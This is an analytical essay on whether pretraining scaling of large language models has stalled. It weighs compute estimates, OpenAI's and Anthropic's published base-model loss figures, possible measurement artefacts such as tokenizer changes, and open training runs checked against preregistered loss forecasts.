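Part of the dispute is over what "stalled" means. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, asks separately whether the scaling law still holds, whether developers are still increasing pretraining compute as fast as before, and how much practical benefit each tenfold increase in compute brings.

Ord thinks the scaling law may well hold and wouldn't be surprised if the curve had no kink. He attributes the slowdown to two other factors. By his account, the pretraining compute of the leading models used to grow more than tenfold a year and now grows less than threefold. He also thinks each tenfold increase is worth less than before, possibly because developers have already trained on all the books and can add only marginal material such as Reddit comments. He estimates that pretraining now contributes roughly half as much to AI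 progress as it did before GPT-4. He calls this at least a temporary slump but doesn't claim that pretraining is dead.

Ord counts only gains that come from adding more chips. If researchers find a way to get a better model out of the same compute, he attributes that gain to their work.

His evidence on the third question is the weakest. He points out that OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5, and that xAI, which had scaled up the most, had only about the fifth-best model. But these companies trained their models differently, and the AI newsletter Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI's Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. Estimates of Grok 4's compute also range from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, so it isn't clear how much more compute it used than its rivals did.

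Ord's first and third answers are compatible because he defines the scaling law in terms of the loss on held-out text drawn at random from the same kind of material as the training text. If developers add a lot of trivial text to the training set, the held-out set becomes more trivial too, and the law can hold while the model learns less and less of value. Testing every model on one fixed collection of valuable text would show whether this is happening.

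Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, replies that pretraining compute may be growing slowly but has not been slowing down. He thinks its growth rate will stay fairly steady from 2022 through 2028. The impression of a stall arose at the end of 2024 because no publicly available model had yet used much more pretraining compute than the original GPT-4, so nobody could see the returns to a larger run.

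Nesov doesn't count GPT-4.5 as a fair test. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were the first models to use both a larger pretraining run to improve their abilities and the RL methods of their day. He estimates that they used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. He expects models trained on the hardware of 2028 to 2030 to use perhaps 900 times GPT-4's compute. On the Chinchilla exponent, that would remove nearly two thirds of GPT-4's loss above the floor. After that he expects compute to grow more slowly, unless an AI company is earning around a trillion dollars a year. He doesn't expect data to be a problem until after 2026, and thinks developers will then have better ways of reusing text.

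Ord and Nesov disagree less than it seems. An 8- to 15-fold increase in compute between March 2023 and late 2025 is about 2.2 to 2.8 times a year, which fits Ord's "less than 3x". Ord calls that a slowdown because he compares it with the years before GPT-4, while Nesov calls it steady because he starts in 2022. Ord says he mostly agrees with Nesov about the scaling law. They still disagree about the value of each tenfold increase, which Nesov's compute estimates can't settle.

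### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI does not publish the figure. The newsletter Transformer, drawing on Epoch's work, reported that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models.

OpenAI didn't have enough spare chips for that. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimated that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. In practice, it would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic.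 Even at one every three years, capacity would have to grow nearly fivefold annually.

For a while, RL on an existing base model also brought gains comparable to those from a larger pretraining run, at a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer, and it could do that sooner with more RL.

A pause like this can easily look like a wall. Suppose all three models had used the same recipe, with GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute and GPT-5 at twice, which is the figure Ord gives from Epoch for OpenAI's leading model in early 2026. The Chinchilla exponent would then imply:

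| Model | Release | Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss above the floor (GPT-4 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 100 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 10 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 | 90 |

The loss falls for two years and then rises when plotted against release date, as if scaling had stopped working. But the same three points lie exactly on the scaling law when plotted against compute. The real training recipes changed between models, so these points are not estimates of OpenAI's actual losses.

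The shortage of chips doesn't prove that returns to pretraining were good. A company disappointed with GPT-4.5 would also have moved its compute to RL, and You believes OpenAI was disappointed because it thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The better test is whether developers increase pretraining compute once they have the chips. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and You's forecast for the first new run of 10^27 FLOP was 2027.

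### Google's claim for Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and its staff presented the model as evidence against a scaling limit. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the gains came from better pretraining and better post-training. Tunguz (2025) reports in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* that Vinyals called the difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 as big as any Google had seen and said there were no walls in sight.

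Vinyals was in a position to know, and the anonymous sources of 2024 may not have been, but he also worked for the company selling the model. His post gave no loss or compute figures. The public evidence was again about the finished product. Tunguz, a venture investor, cites wins over OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks and a record score on LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers. Post-training affects all of these results.

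"Better pretraining" can also refer to changes in data and method or to more compute. In Ord's terms, the first comes from adding researchers and the second from adding chips. Tunguz claims that Gemini 3 has the same number of parameters as Gemini 2.5, about a trillion, but gives no source. If he is right, the gain came from more text or a better recipe, and it would be weak evidence about the returns to a larger network. Nesov instead treats Gemini 3 Pro as one of the first models to benefit from more pretraining compute. Google's statement is good evidence that its pretraining was still improving in 2025, but it can't show how much a tenfold increase in compute improved the model.

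### Task scores since 2024

Models' scores on tasks did not stall, whatever happened to pretraining. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

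This is strong evidence that AI progress as a whole did not stall in late 2024. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because a finished model's score on the index depends on its RL training and how long it reasons before answering, as well as on its base model. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, around the time the index began rising faster.

An annual rise of 15 points that is 90% faster than before implies an earlier rate of about 8 points. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 8 came from pretraining. If pretraining continued to add 8 points a year, RL and longer reasoning would have added the other 7. If pretraining's contribution fell by half, as Ord estimates, they would have added 11, and if it fell to zero, they would have added all 15. The index would look the same in all three cases. RL also tends to work better on a stronger base model, so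 even dividing the gains this way is too simple.

To separate them, researchers would need to test base models before any RL, with the same questions and the same amount of reasoning, or measure their loss on the same held-out text. Ord has doubts about how far RL itself can scale.

### The AI100 report

The claim that scaling is near its limit returned with more authority in November 2026, in the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Stanford University runs the study, which publishes an assessment of the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12 that wrote the report, and its members included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's main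 findings. The first is that scaling produced the most important advances in generative AI of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

The panel still expects AI to improve through better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. It also acknowledges that such forecasts are hard. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the 2021 panel did not foresee ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a page announcing a talk by Wooldridge, raises the question of why AI experts underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

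The two reasons behind the finding are that good new text is scarce and that compute has become too expensive. Neither implies that a transformer given more text and compute would stop improving. The first reason agrees with what the GPT-4.5 team said about its own work, but it adds some independent support only if the panel reached it without relying on the team's public statements.

Infobae reports that a leading model cost about $5 million to develop in 2021 and that training one costs nearly $500 million in 2026. The scaling law would lead one to expect a steep rise like this hundredfold increase in five years, but the cost figures don't show whether developers got the forecast improvement or a smaller one. The increase is also consistent with companies still finding it worthwhile to spend more on each new model.

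The cost argument is stronger as a forecast. The largest companies can afford a $500 million run. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend $85 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the newsletter Transformer. If cost rises in proportion to compute, the next tenfold increase takes a run to $5 billion, and the one after that to $50 billion, more than half of Alphabet's 2025 budget. Cheaper chips would slow this rise, and higher revenue would help cover it, but the panel also found that AI "is not yet paying its way". Developers could therefore run out of money for larger runs within two more tenfold increases, even if the loss keeps falling as the scaling law predicts.

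## OpenAI's loss figures from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short of its forecast, because OpenAI had not published its models' losses. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of them from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, plus one point for an unreleased model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed in the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers agree on how low they may push the loss until they can monitor their models better.

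The loss hardly moved for almost three years and then fell steeply in 2026. The chart plots loss against time, and several things other than extra compute could have produced this pattern, so the fall is not enough to refute the claim that pretraining has stalled.

### What OpenAI measured

The losses are for base models, so they leave out whatever RL and longer reasoning add. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of code from its internal codebase, which it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The values aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, since code is usually easier to predict than prose and the tokens differ.

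Pachocki's text gives rounded values for a few models. More exact values appear second-hand, in coverage of a reply by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The fullest account is 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the same losses for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, but both reports draw on Kaplan's post, so they don't independently confirm each other.

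| Model | Date | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 机器之心 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 | 机器之心 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 机器之心 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 机器之心 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 机器之心 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 机器之心 |

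Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, points out that, except for GPT-4.5, the chart shows little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He says improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

The flat stretch probably contains fewer pretraining runs than models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, as one would expect if OpenAI built its first reasoning models on GPT-4o's base model or a lightly updated version of it. In that case, the three points reflect a single pretraining run and can't show that new runs had stopped helping.

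*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) with Tom Cunningham for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two connected straight lines to the chart, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. The steeper line also rests on a handful of models from about nine months.

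### How big the fall is

Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together instead of adding them). If the loss falls from 0.913, which rounds to OpenAI's figure for GPT-4, to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, this probability rises from about 40% to 47%, a relative increase of 16%. The gain compounds over a passage, so for 100 tokens of code, the typical probability of the whole passage goes up about four million times.

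The share of the possible improvement that this fall of 0.152 represents depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, and Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know where it is. The floor is above zero because code contains choices no model could predict, such as variable names. If it were 0.5, GPT-4's loss would have been 0.413 above it, and the fall would have removed 37% of that reducible loss, compared with 58% if the floor were 0.65.

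The difference is much larger in terms of compute. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, a developer who changed only the compute would need about 21 times GPT-4's compute to remove 37% of the reducible loss, and about 310 times to remove 58%. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, those amounts are roughly 4 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The larger figure is about six times the 10^27 FLOP run that Josh You did not expect until 2027. The same chart is therefore compatible with a fall in loss that compute alone might have produced and with one that needed much better methods.

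Unless the measurement is wrong, the floor can't be above the internal model's loss of 0.732, so the level of about 0.90 at which OpenAI's models stayed for so long was not a limit set by the text. Someone fitting a curve to the points available at the end of 2025 could easily have concluded that the text did set a limit there.

A later plateau would be just as ambiguous, because either the unpredictability of the code or a limit of the architecture could cause it. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it approaches the floor, with each small reduction then bringing a larger increase in intelligence.

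### Is pretraining still paying?

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher and author of textbooks on language models, says the chart confirms what he argued the year before. He thinks pretraining never stopped improving but became boring, while attention moved to RL. If the measurement holds up, he is right that new base models are still getting better in 2026. He would also love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

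Testing for a scaling limit requires a plot of loss against training compute. When loss is plotted by date, a flat line from 2023 to 2025 isn't evidence that adding compute had stopped lowering loss, because GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. A steep line in 2026 could come from a much larger run, a better training recipe or both, so it isn't evidence that compute now lowers loss more effectively.

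OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and less to automation, though AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Pachocki doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements together and then used its spare compute for a few progressively larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would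 have been enough time, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the timing well. It would also make the rate of 0.156 a year a poor guide to the future, because a company can spend a two-year backlog only once.

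GPT-4.5's published loss allows a rough check on how much compute contributed. The model used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which should have removed about 29% of the loss above the floor, according to the Chinchilla exponent. Its loss was 0.037 lower than GPT-4's. That would be a 29% reduction if the floor were about 0.79, but OpenAI's later models have reached losses below 0.79, so the floor must be lower. With a floor of 0.5, the reduction was only 9%.

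GPT-4.5 therefore improved less than the Chinchilla exponent predicts, but that prediction is not OpenAI's own forecast. The exponent comes from a different training recipe and from general text, and returns on code may be lower. People who tested GPT-4.5 before its release thought it had improved more in language than in coding, so a test on prose might have shown a larger gain. Mark Chen's claim that the returns were unchanged could still be true relative to OpenAI's forecast.

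The same figures make it unlikely that compute alone produced the fall in 2026. If every tenfold increase in compute had kept removing 9% of the loss above a floor of 0.5, getting from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken nearly 80,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, which no company could have used. This estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from one small difference between two models. If GPT-4.5 had gained twice as much, the required compute would drop to about 210 times GPT-4's, or roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is still about four times the compute of the run that You expected only in 2027, so better methods or better data probably account for much of the fall.

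According to 机器之心, Kaplan similarly says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability at Anthropic, and his colleague Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. That limit is under five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and below Vladimir Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, although McCandlish's statement doesn't cover that model, which came out in 2025. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use a great deal of it.

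This leaves the question of an architectural wall open. Pachocki doesn't name the changes behind the fall, so they may include a new architecture. The chart could look much the same if OpenAI's older design had reached a wall at 0.90 and a new design had then got past it. A chart of the best language models would have looked similar when transformers replaced LSTMs. The main evidence against this reading is that GPT-4.5 got below GPT-4o before the general fall began. But the gap is only 0.028, and Kaplan and colleagues found that otherwise identical runs could differ by 0.02.

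### Could the shape be a measurement artefact?

Mowshowitz says Toby Ord is concerned that it could. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and adds that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

A small test set makes it harder to measure any one model's loss than to compare models, because an unusually difficult file raises the loss of every model. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the whole fall in 2026, which is several times the variation of 0.02 between runs. Errors that favour newer models would be a more serious problem than either of these.

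One candidate is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change from the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, called cl100k, to the o200k tokenizer of GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so it can often cover the same text with fewer tokens. Suppose that a million bytes of code make 250,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 3% fewer with the new one, and that two models predict the code equally well:

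| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250,000 | 242,500 |
| Total loss (nats) | 228,250 | 228,250 |
| Loss per token | 0.913 | 0.941 |
| Bits per byte | 0.329 | 0.329 |

The loss per token rises by 0.028. If this happened on OpenAI's chart, GPT-4o was a larger improvement on GPT-4 than the chart suggests, and part of the flat stretch is an artefact. Correcting for it would make the earlier decline steeper and the acceleration smaller. It would also increase GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 from 0.037 to 0.065. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

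Using code as the test is a bigger worry for 2026. Developers decide how much code goes into the training text, and Raschka mentions this as the kind of unglamorous work that may bring further gains. If OpenAI raised the share of code to build better programming assistants, its models would predict code better without necessarily predicting an essay or a legal contract any better. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem when he explains that the chart leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they learned from a different mixture of text, which makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability.

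The age of the code may matter too. Newer models can learn from public code that uses recent libraries and conventions, which older models may never have seen. If OpenAI's test set contains a lot of recent code, some of the newer models' advantage comes from more up-to-date training data. Testing the models on several kinds of text from different years would show whether either effect is large.

### Microsoft's figure and bits per byte

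Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, soon announced that MAI-2 Base, a base model Microsoft had trained itself, had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. He described this as in "the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given permission to use the set, and Suleyman considered the numbers directly comparable because MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer. Mowshowitz quotes the statement in full.

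A second company has also got well below 0.90, so the fall is less likely to come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training text. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its codebase, they may have an advantage over MAI-2, because they will have learned the company's internal libraries and habits. But a shift towards more code in training would lower both companies' losses, so MAI-2's result doesn't rule out that explanation. Suleyman gave no compute figure in his statement either.

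Few laboratories could repeat what Microsoft did, since they use different tokenizers and have no access to OpenAI's code. Suleyman suggested that comparisons between them might have to use bits per byte, the kind of measure Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and Gopher:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. A model that scores 0.329 bits per byte, as in the example above, could in principle compress the code to about 4% of its size, because each byte normally takes eight bits.

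Bits per byte corrects only for tokenization. Laboratories would still have to use the same text, which Suleyman said would require other test sets. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could make a shared test set fairly easily, but that agreeing on what counts as a fair measurement would be harder. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to a token that occurs in the text. Subtler differences can arise without any intention to mislead, for example if a company trains a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in blanks.

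According to 机器之心, Kaplan says ordinary training decisions can also make the loss look worse without weakening the model after RL. His examples are how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of a run, the use of additional training objectives, and a mismatch between the format of the test data and the training data. A company's losses are therefore most informative when it kept these factors the same from one model to the next, and OpenAI hasn't shown that it did over four years.

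Anthropic's losses, measured on a different test, provide a partial check. Kaplan (2026) published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. 机器之心 reported that they fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and the best internal model had 0.225 in November. The levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but Anthropic's losses also fell overall, with a flat stretch followed by a clear improvement.

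The acceleration is much weaker at Anthropic. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast. Part of that difference comes from comparing a released model with an unreleased one, since a company usually has a model for some time before releasing it. Between Mythos Preview in April and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.243, or about 0.017 a year, no faster than in the early years. Anthropic's data are good evidence that base models were still improving in 2026, but they don't confirm a sevenfold acceleration across the industry.

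### Loss levels and new abilities

Pachocki argues for tracking the loss because surprising new abilities have appeared as it fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. This led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Models below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and it began to get groundbreaking results when it moved to a model at about 0.76.

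He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss. This makes the link between loss and ability hard to test, because OpenAI matched the abilities to the loss levels afterwards. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematical results but doesn't think it shows that the lower loss caused them, since many things about the models improve together. The model that solved the problems presumably also had better RL training than its predecessors.

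Models with nearly equal losses show how much the rest of training can matter. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives GPT-4o 127 points, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although their base losses are all between 0.902 and 0.904. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three and scored 137. Scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with practically no change in loss.

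The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is the most useful for judging pretraining, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored ten points higher. The two models also differ in post-training, so the larger pretraining run may not account for the whole gain, but the comparison suggests that the small drop in loss brought some improvement.

The loss series also helps clarify how much pretraining contributed to AI progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which scores alone couldn't. GPT-5 scored about 24 points more than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and it came out during the flat stretch. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. "Almost entirely" is too strong if the tokenizer hid some of the improvement, but pretraining probably still contributed less at OpenAI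 than across the field, where Ord estimated that its contribution had fallen to half its former level.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. The loss began falling faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the capabilities index, 机器之心 reports. One possible reason is that equal steps on either scale don't represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares a model's loss to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly, and finds similar problems with the index. A loss that falls seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean that models are gaining intelligence seven times as fast. Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

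Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's rate for 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from its internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. Pachocki says he doesn't know what those abilities will be, so reaching that range would test the loss trend more clearly than the link between loss and capability.

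## Open training runs checked against their forecasts

OpenAI's chart shows the losses its models reached but not the losses the company forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those runs did worse than forecast. A few open projects publish both, and some record the forecast before the run finishes.

### How the test works

A developer fits a scaling law to a series of small runs, uses it to forecast the loss at the planned large run's compute, and records the forecast before knowing the result. The developer then trains the large model with the same recipe and subtracts the forecast from the final loss. A positive difference means the run did worse than forecast.

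The forecast has to be made before the result is known, because there are many defensible ways to fit a curve and someone who knows the result can easily choose one that reproduces it. The run also has to finish, because loss usually falls quickly near the end, when the developer lowers the learning rate. A model halfway through training will therefore look worse than a forecast of its final state.

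The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same methods. Each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP going by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any of its results, and the final loss on held-out internal code was very close to the forecast. OpenAI published a graph but not the model's size or compute, so nobody else could repeat the check. Still, a forecast that holds across a factor of 10,000 in compute is strong evidence that pretraining had not reached a limit by 2023.

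### Marin's forecasts

Marin is a laboratory that trains its models in public. *About Delphi*, which describes Marin's first suite of models for studying scaling, reports that the team predicted the final loss of the largest one to within 0.2%. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 300 times as much as the largest runs used to fit the prediction. For a loss between 2 and 2.5, an error of 0.2% is 0.004 to 0.005 nats.

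*Meta Models* (2026), which studies whether a general-purpose statistical model can predict training results, compares the Delphi team's forecast with seven large runs: three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The forecast missed by an average of 0.018 nats, about four times the miss reported for the largest run. If both figures refer to the same text, the closer match on the largest run was partly luck.

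The same paper fitted a standard Chinchilla formula to the 81 smaller Delphi runs, and its predictions for the seven large ones were off by 0.149 nats on average. The models and their losses were the same for both forecasts, so a run can look almost exactly on track or far off depending on the forecast.

Marin then tried the test on a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team committed to a forecast loss of 2.252 before training began. The run reportedly finished with a lower loss, which is a better result for the model but still means the forecast was too pessimistic.

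A later Marin run was too incomplete to test its forecast. On 25 August 2026, with less than 4% of the training done, *Meta Models* fixed its forecast of the final loss at 2.031. The run's public record listed it as crashed on 24 September, when it was about 15% complete. The last loss the paper scored was 2.2525, which is 0.22 above the forecast. That gap is not evidence for or against a limit, because about 85% of the training remained.

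The intermediate losses are more useful for checking the forecasts. Marin's own scaling law, which puts the loss floor at 1.5, missed them by 0.058 on average, and the *Meta Models* forecast, which also used the run's first few results, missed by 0.022. *Meta Models* gave a range of 1.850 to 2.455 for the final loss, so wide that only a very bad run would have ended above it.

### How large a gap counts

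Delphi's average miss of 0.018 is a reasonable standard for judging other forecasts. Because it compares forecasts with finished models, it includes both errors in the fit and random variation between runs. A shortfall of 0.02 would therefore be ordinary, and Kaplan and colleagues attributed a difference of that size to random starting points alone. A shortfall of 0.05 would be nearly three times the average miss and worth investigating. This threshold is based on only seven runs at three sizes. It also assumes that the training recipe is as consistent as Delphi's and that the forecast extrapolates no further from its small runs than Delphi's did.

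A threshold of 0.05 is quite lenient in terms of compute. At Chinchilla's distance from the floor, lowering the loss by 0.05 takes about four times the compute. A large run that did only as well as a normal run with a third of the compute would finish about 0.045 above its forecast and still pass.

A developer can learn more by training several large models of increasing size. Chance should put some models' losses above the forecast and some below, whereas a limit should put all of the largest models' losses above it, by a growing amount. But even without a limit, errors grow as forecasts extrapolate further. The best predictor in *Meta Models* missed Delphi's runs by 0.005 nats at 10^21 FLOP, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. The developer should therefore refit the law with each new run included and check whether the next run is also worse than forecast. If this keeps happening, the curve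 is bending.

Early results from a run can give some warning. Adding the first fifth of each of the seven Delphi runs to the forecast data cut the average error for the rest of the curve from 0.058 to 0.025. But the forecast improved for only four of the seven, so an early deviation is a reason to look for a fault but doesn't prove there is one.

### A loss curve without a forecast

Most open projects publish less than this. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), shows the complete, unsmoothed loss curve for a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token. Arcee AI, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI trained the model on 17 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times as much as the largest Delphi run.

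The training loss falls smoothly to the end of the run, but the report gives no forecast to compare it with. The team also changed the training text twice during the run, each time adding more code and mathematics, so part of any drop after a switch may come from the new text being easier to predict. The team trained two smaller models beforehand to check its recipe, but it used a different mixture of data, so those models are a poor basis for a scaling law.

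| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Forecast loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's estimate) | not published | shown only on a graph | very close to the forecast, according to OpenAI |
| Largest Delphi model | 10^23 | 628 billion | no figure in Marin's description | within 0.2% of the forecast |
| Marin's mixture-of-experts model | 10^23 | about 1 trillion (from its size and compute) | 2.252 | reportedly lower |
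| Trinity Large | about 1.3 × 10^24 | 17 trillion | none in the technical report | training curve only |

None of these runs fell short of a published forecast. But the two Marin runs used about 1/200 of GPT-4's estimated compute, so they can't show whether the largest runs of 2026 are on trend. The published forecasts may also be a biased sample, because a laboratory that missed a private forecast would have little reason to publish it.

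### Loss spikes and false plateaus

Training loss sometimes jumps within a few steps and then comes back down. These loss spikes are a stability problem. An unusual batch of text, or numbers growing too large inside the network, can cause a bad update to the parameters, which further training then has to repair. A scaling law forecasts the final loss of a run that went well. A scaling limit would appear as a gradual flattening, even in a run without spikes.

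The loss spiked many times while Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. Marin says in its retrospective that training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, though with more spikes than its 8-billion-parameter model had. Some outside observers told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Training then became seriously unstable, and the team added QK-norm, which limits the size of the numbers that attention compares. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the spikes disappeared and the loss returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens.

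The recovery after adding QK-norm suggests that the old design had not reached its limit. Although QK-norm changes the architecture, it only returned the loss to the path the team already expected.

The first attempts to train Trinity Large could more easily be mistaken for a scaling limit. The loss fell normally at first, and the router spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts. Then the load became increasingly uneven until some experts collapsed, and both the loss and the test scores stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues tried a lower learning rate and two other targeted changes, each of which helped for a while before the plateau returned.

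The team was short of time, so it applied six changes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts, more precise arithmetic and extra layers without experts. One of the six, a small added penalty in the training objective, initially did nothing because of a bug. The loss then fell smoothly to a lower level. Nobody knows which of the changes fixed the problem, but the plateau clearly wasn't a limit of transformers or mixture-of-experts models in general. If the team had run out of money after the first few attempts, it could have honestly reported that its model had stopped improving with more training.

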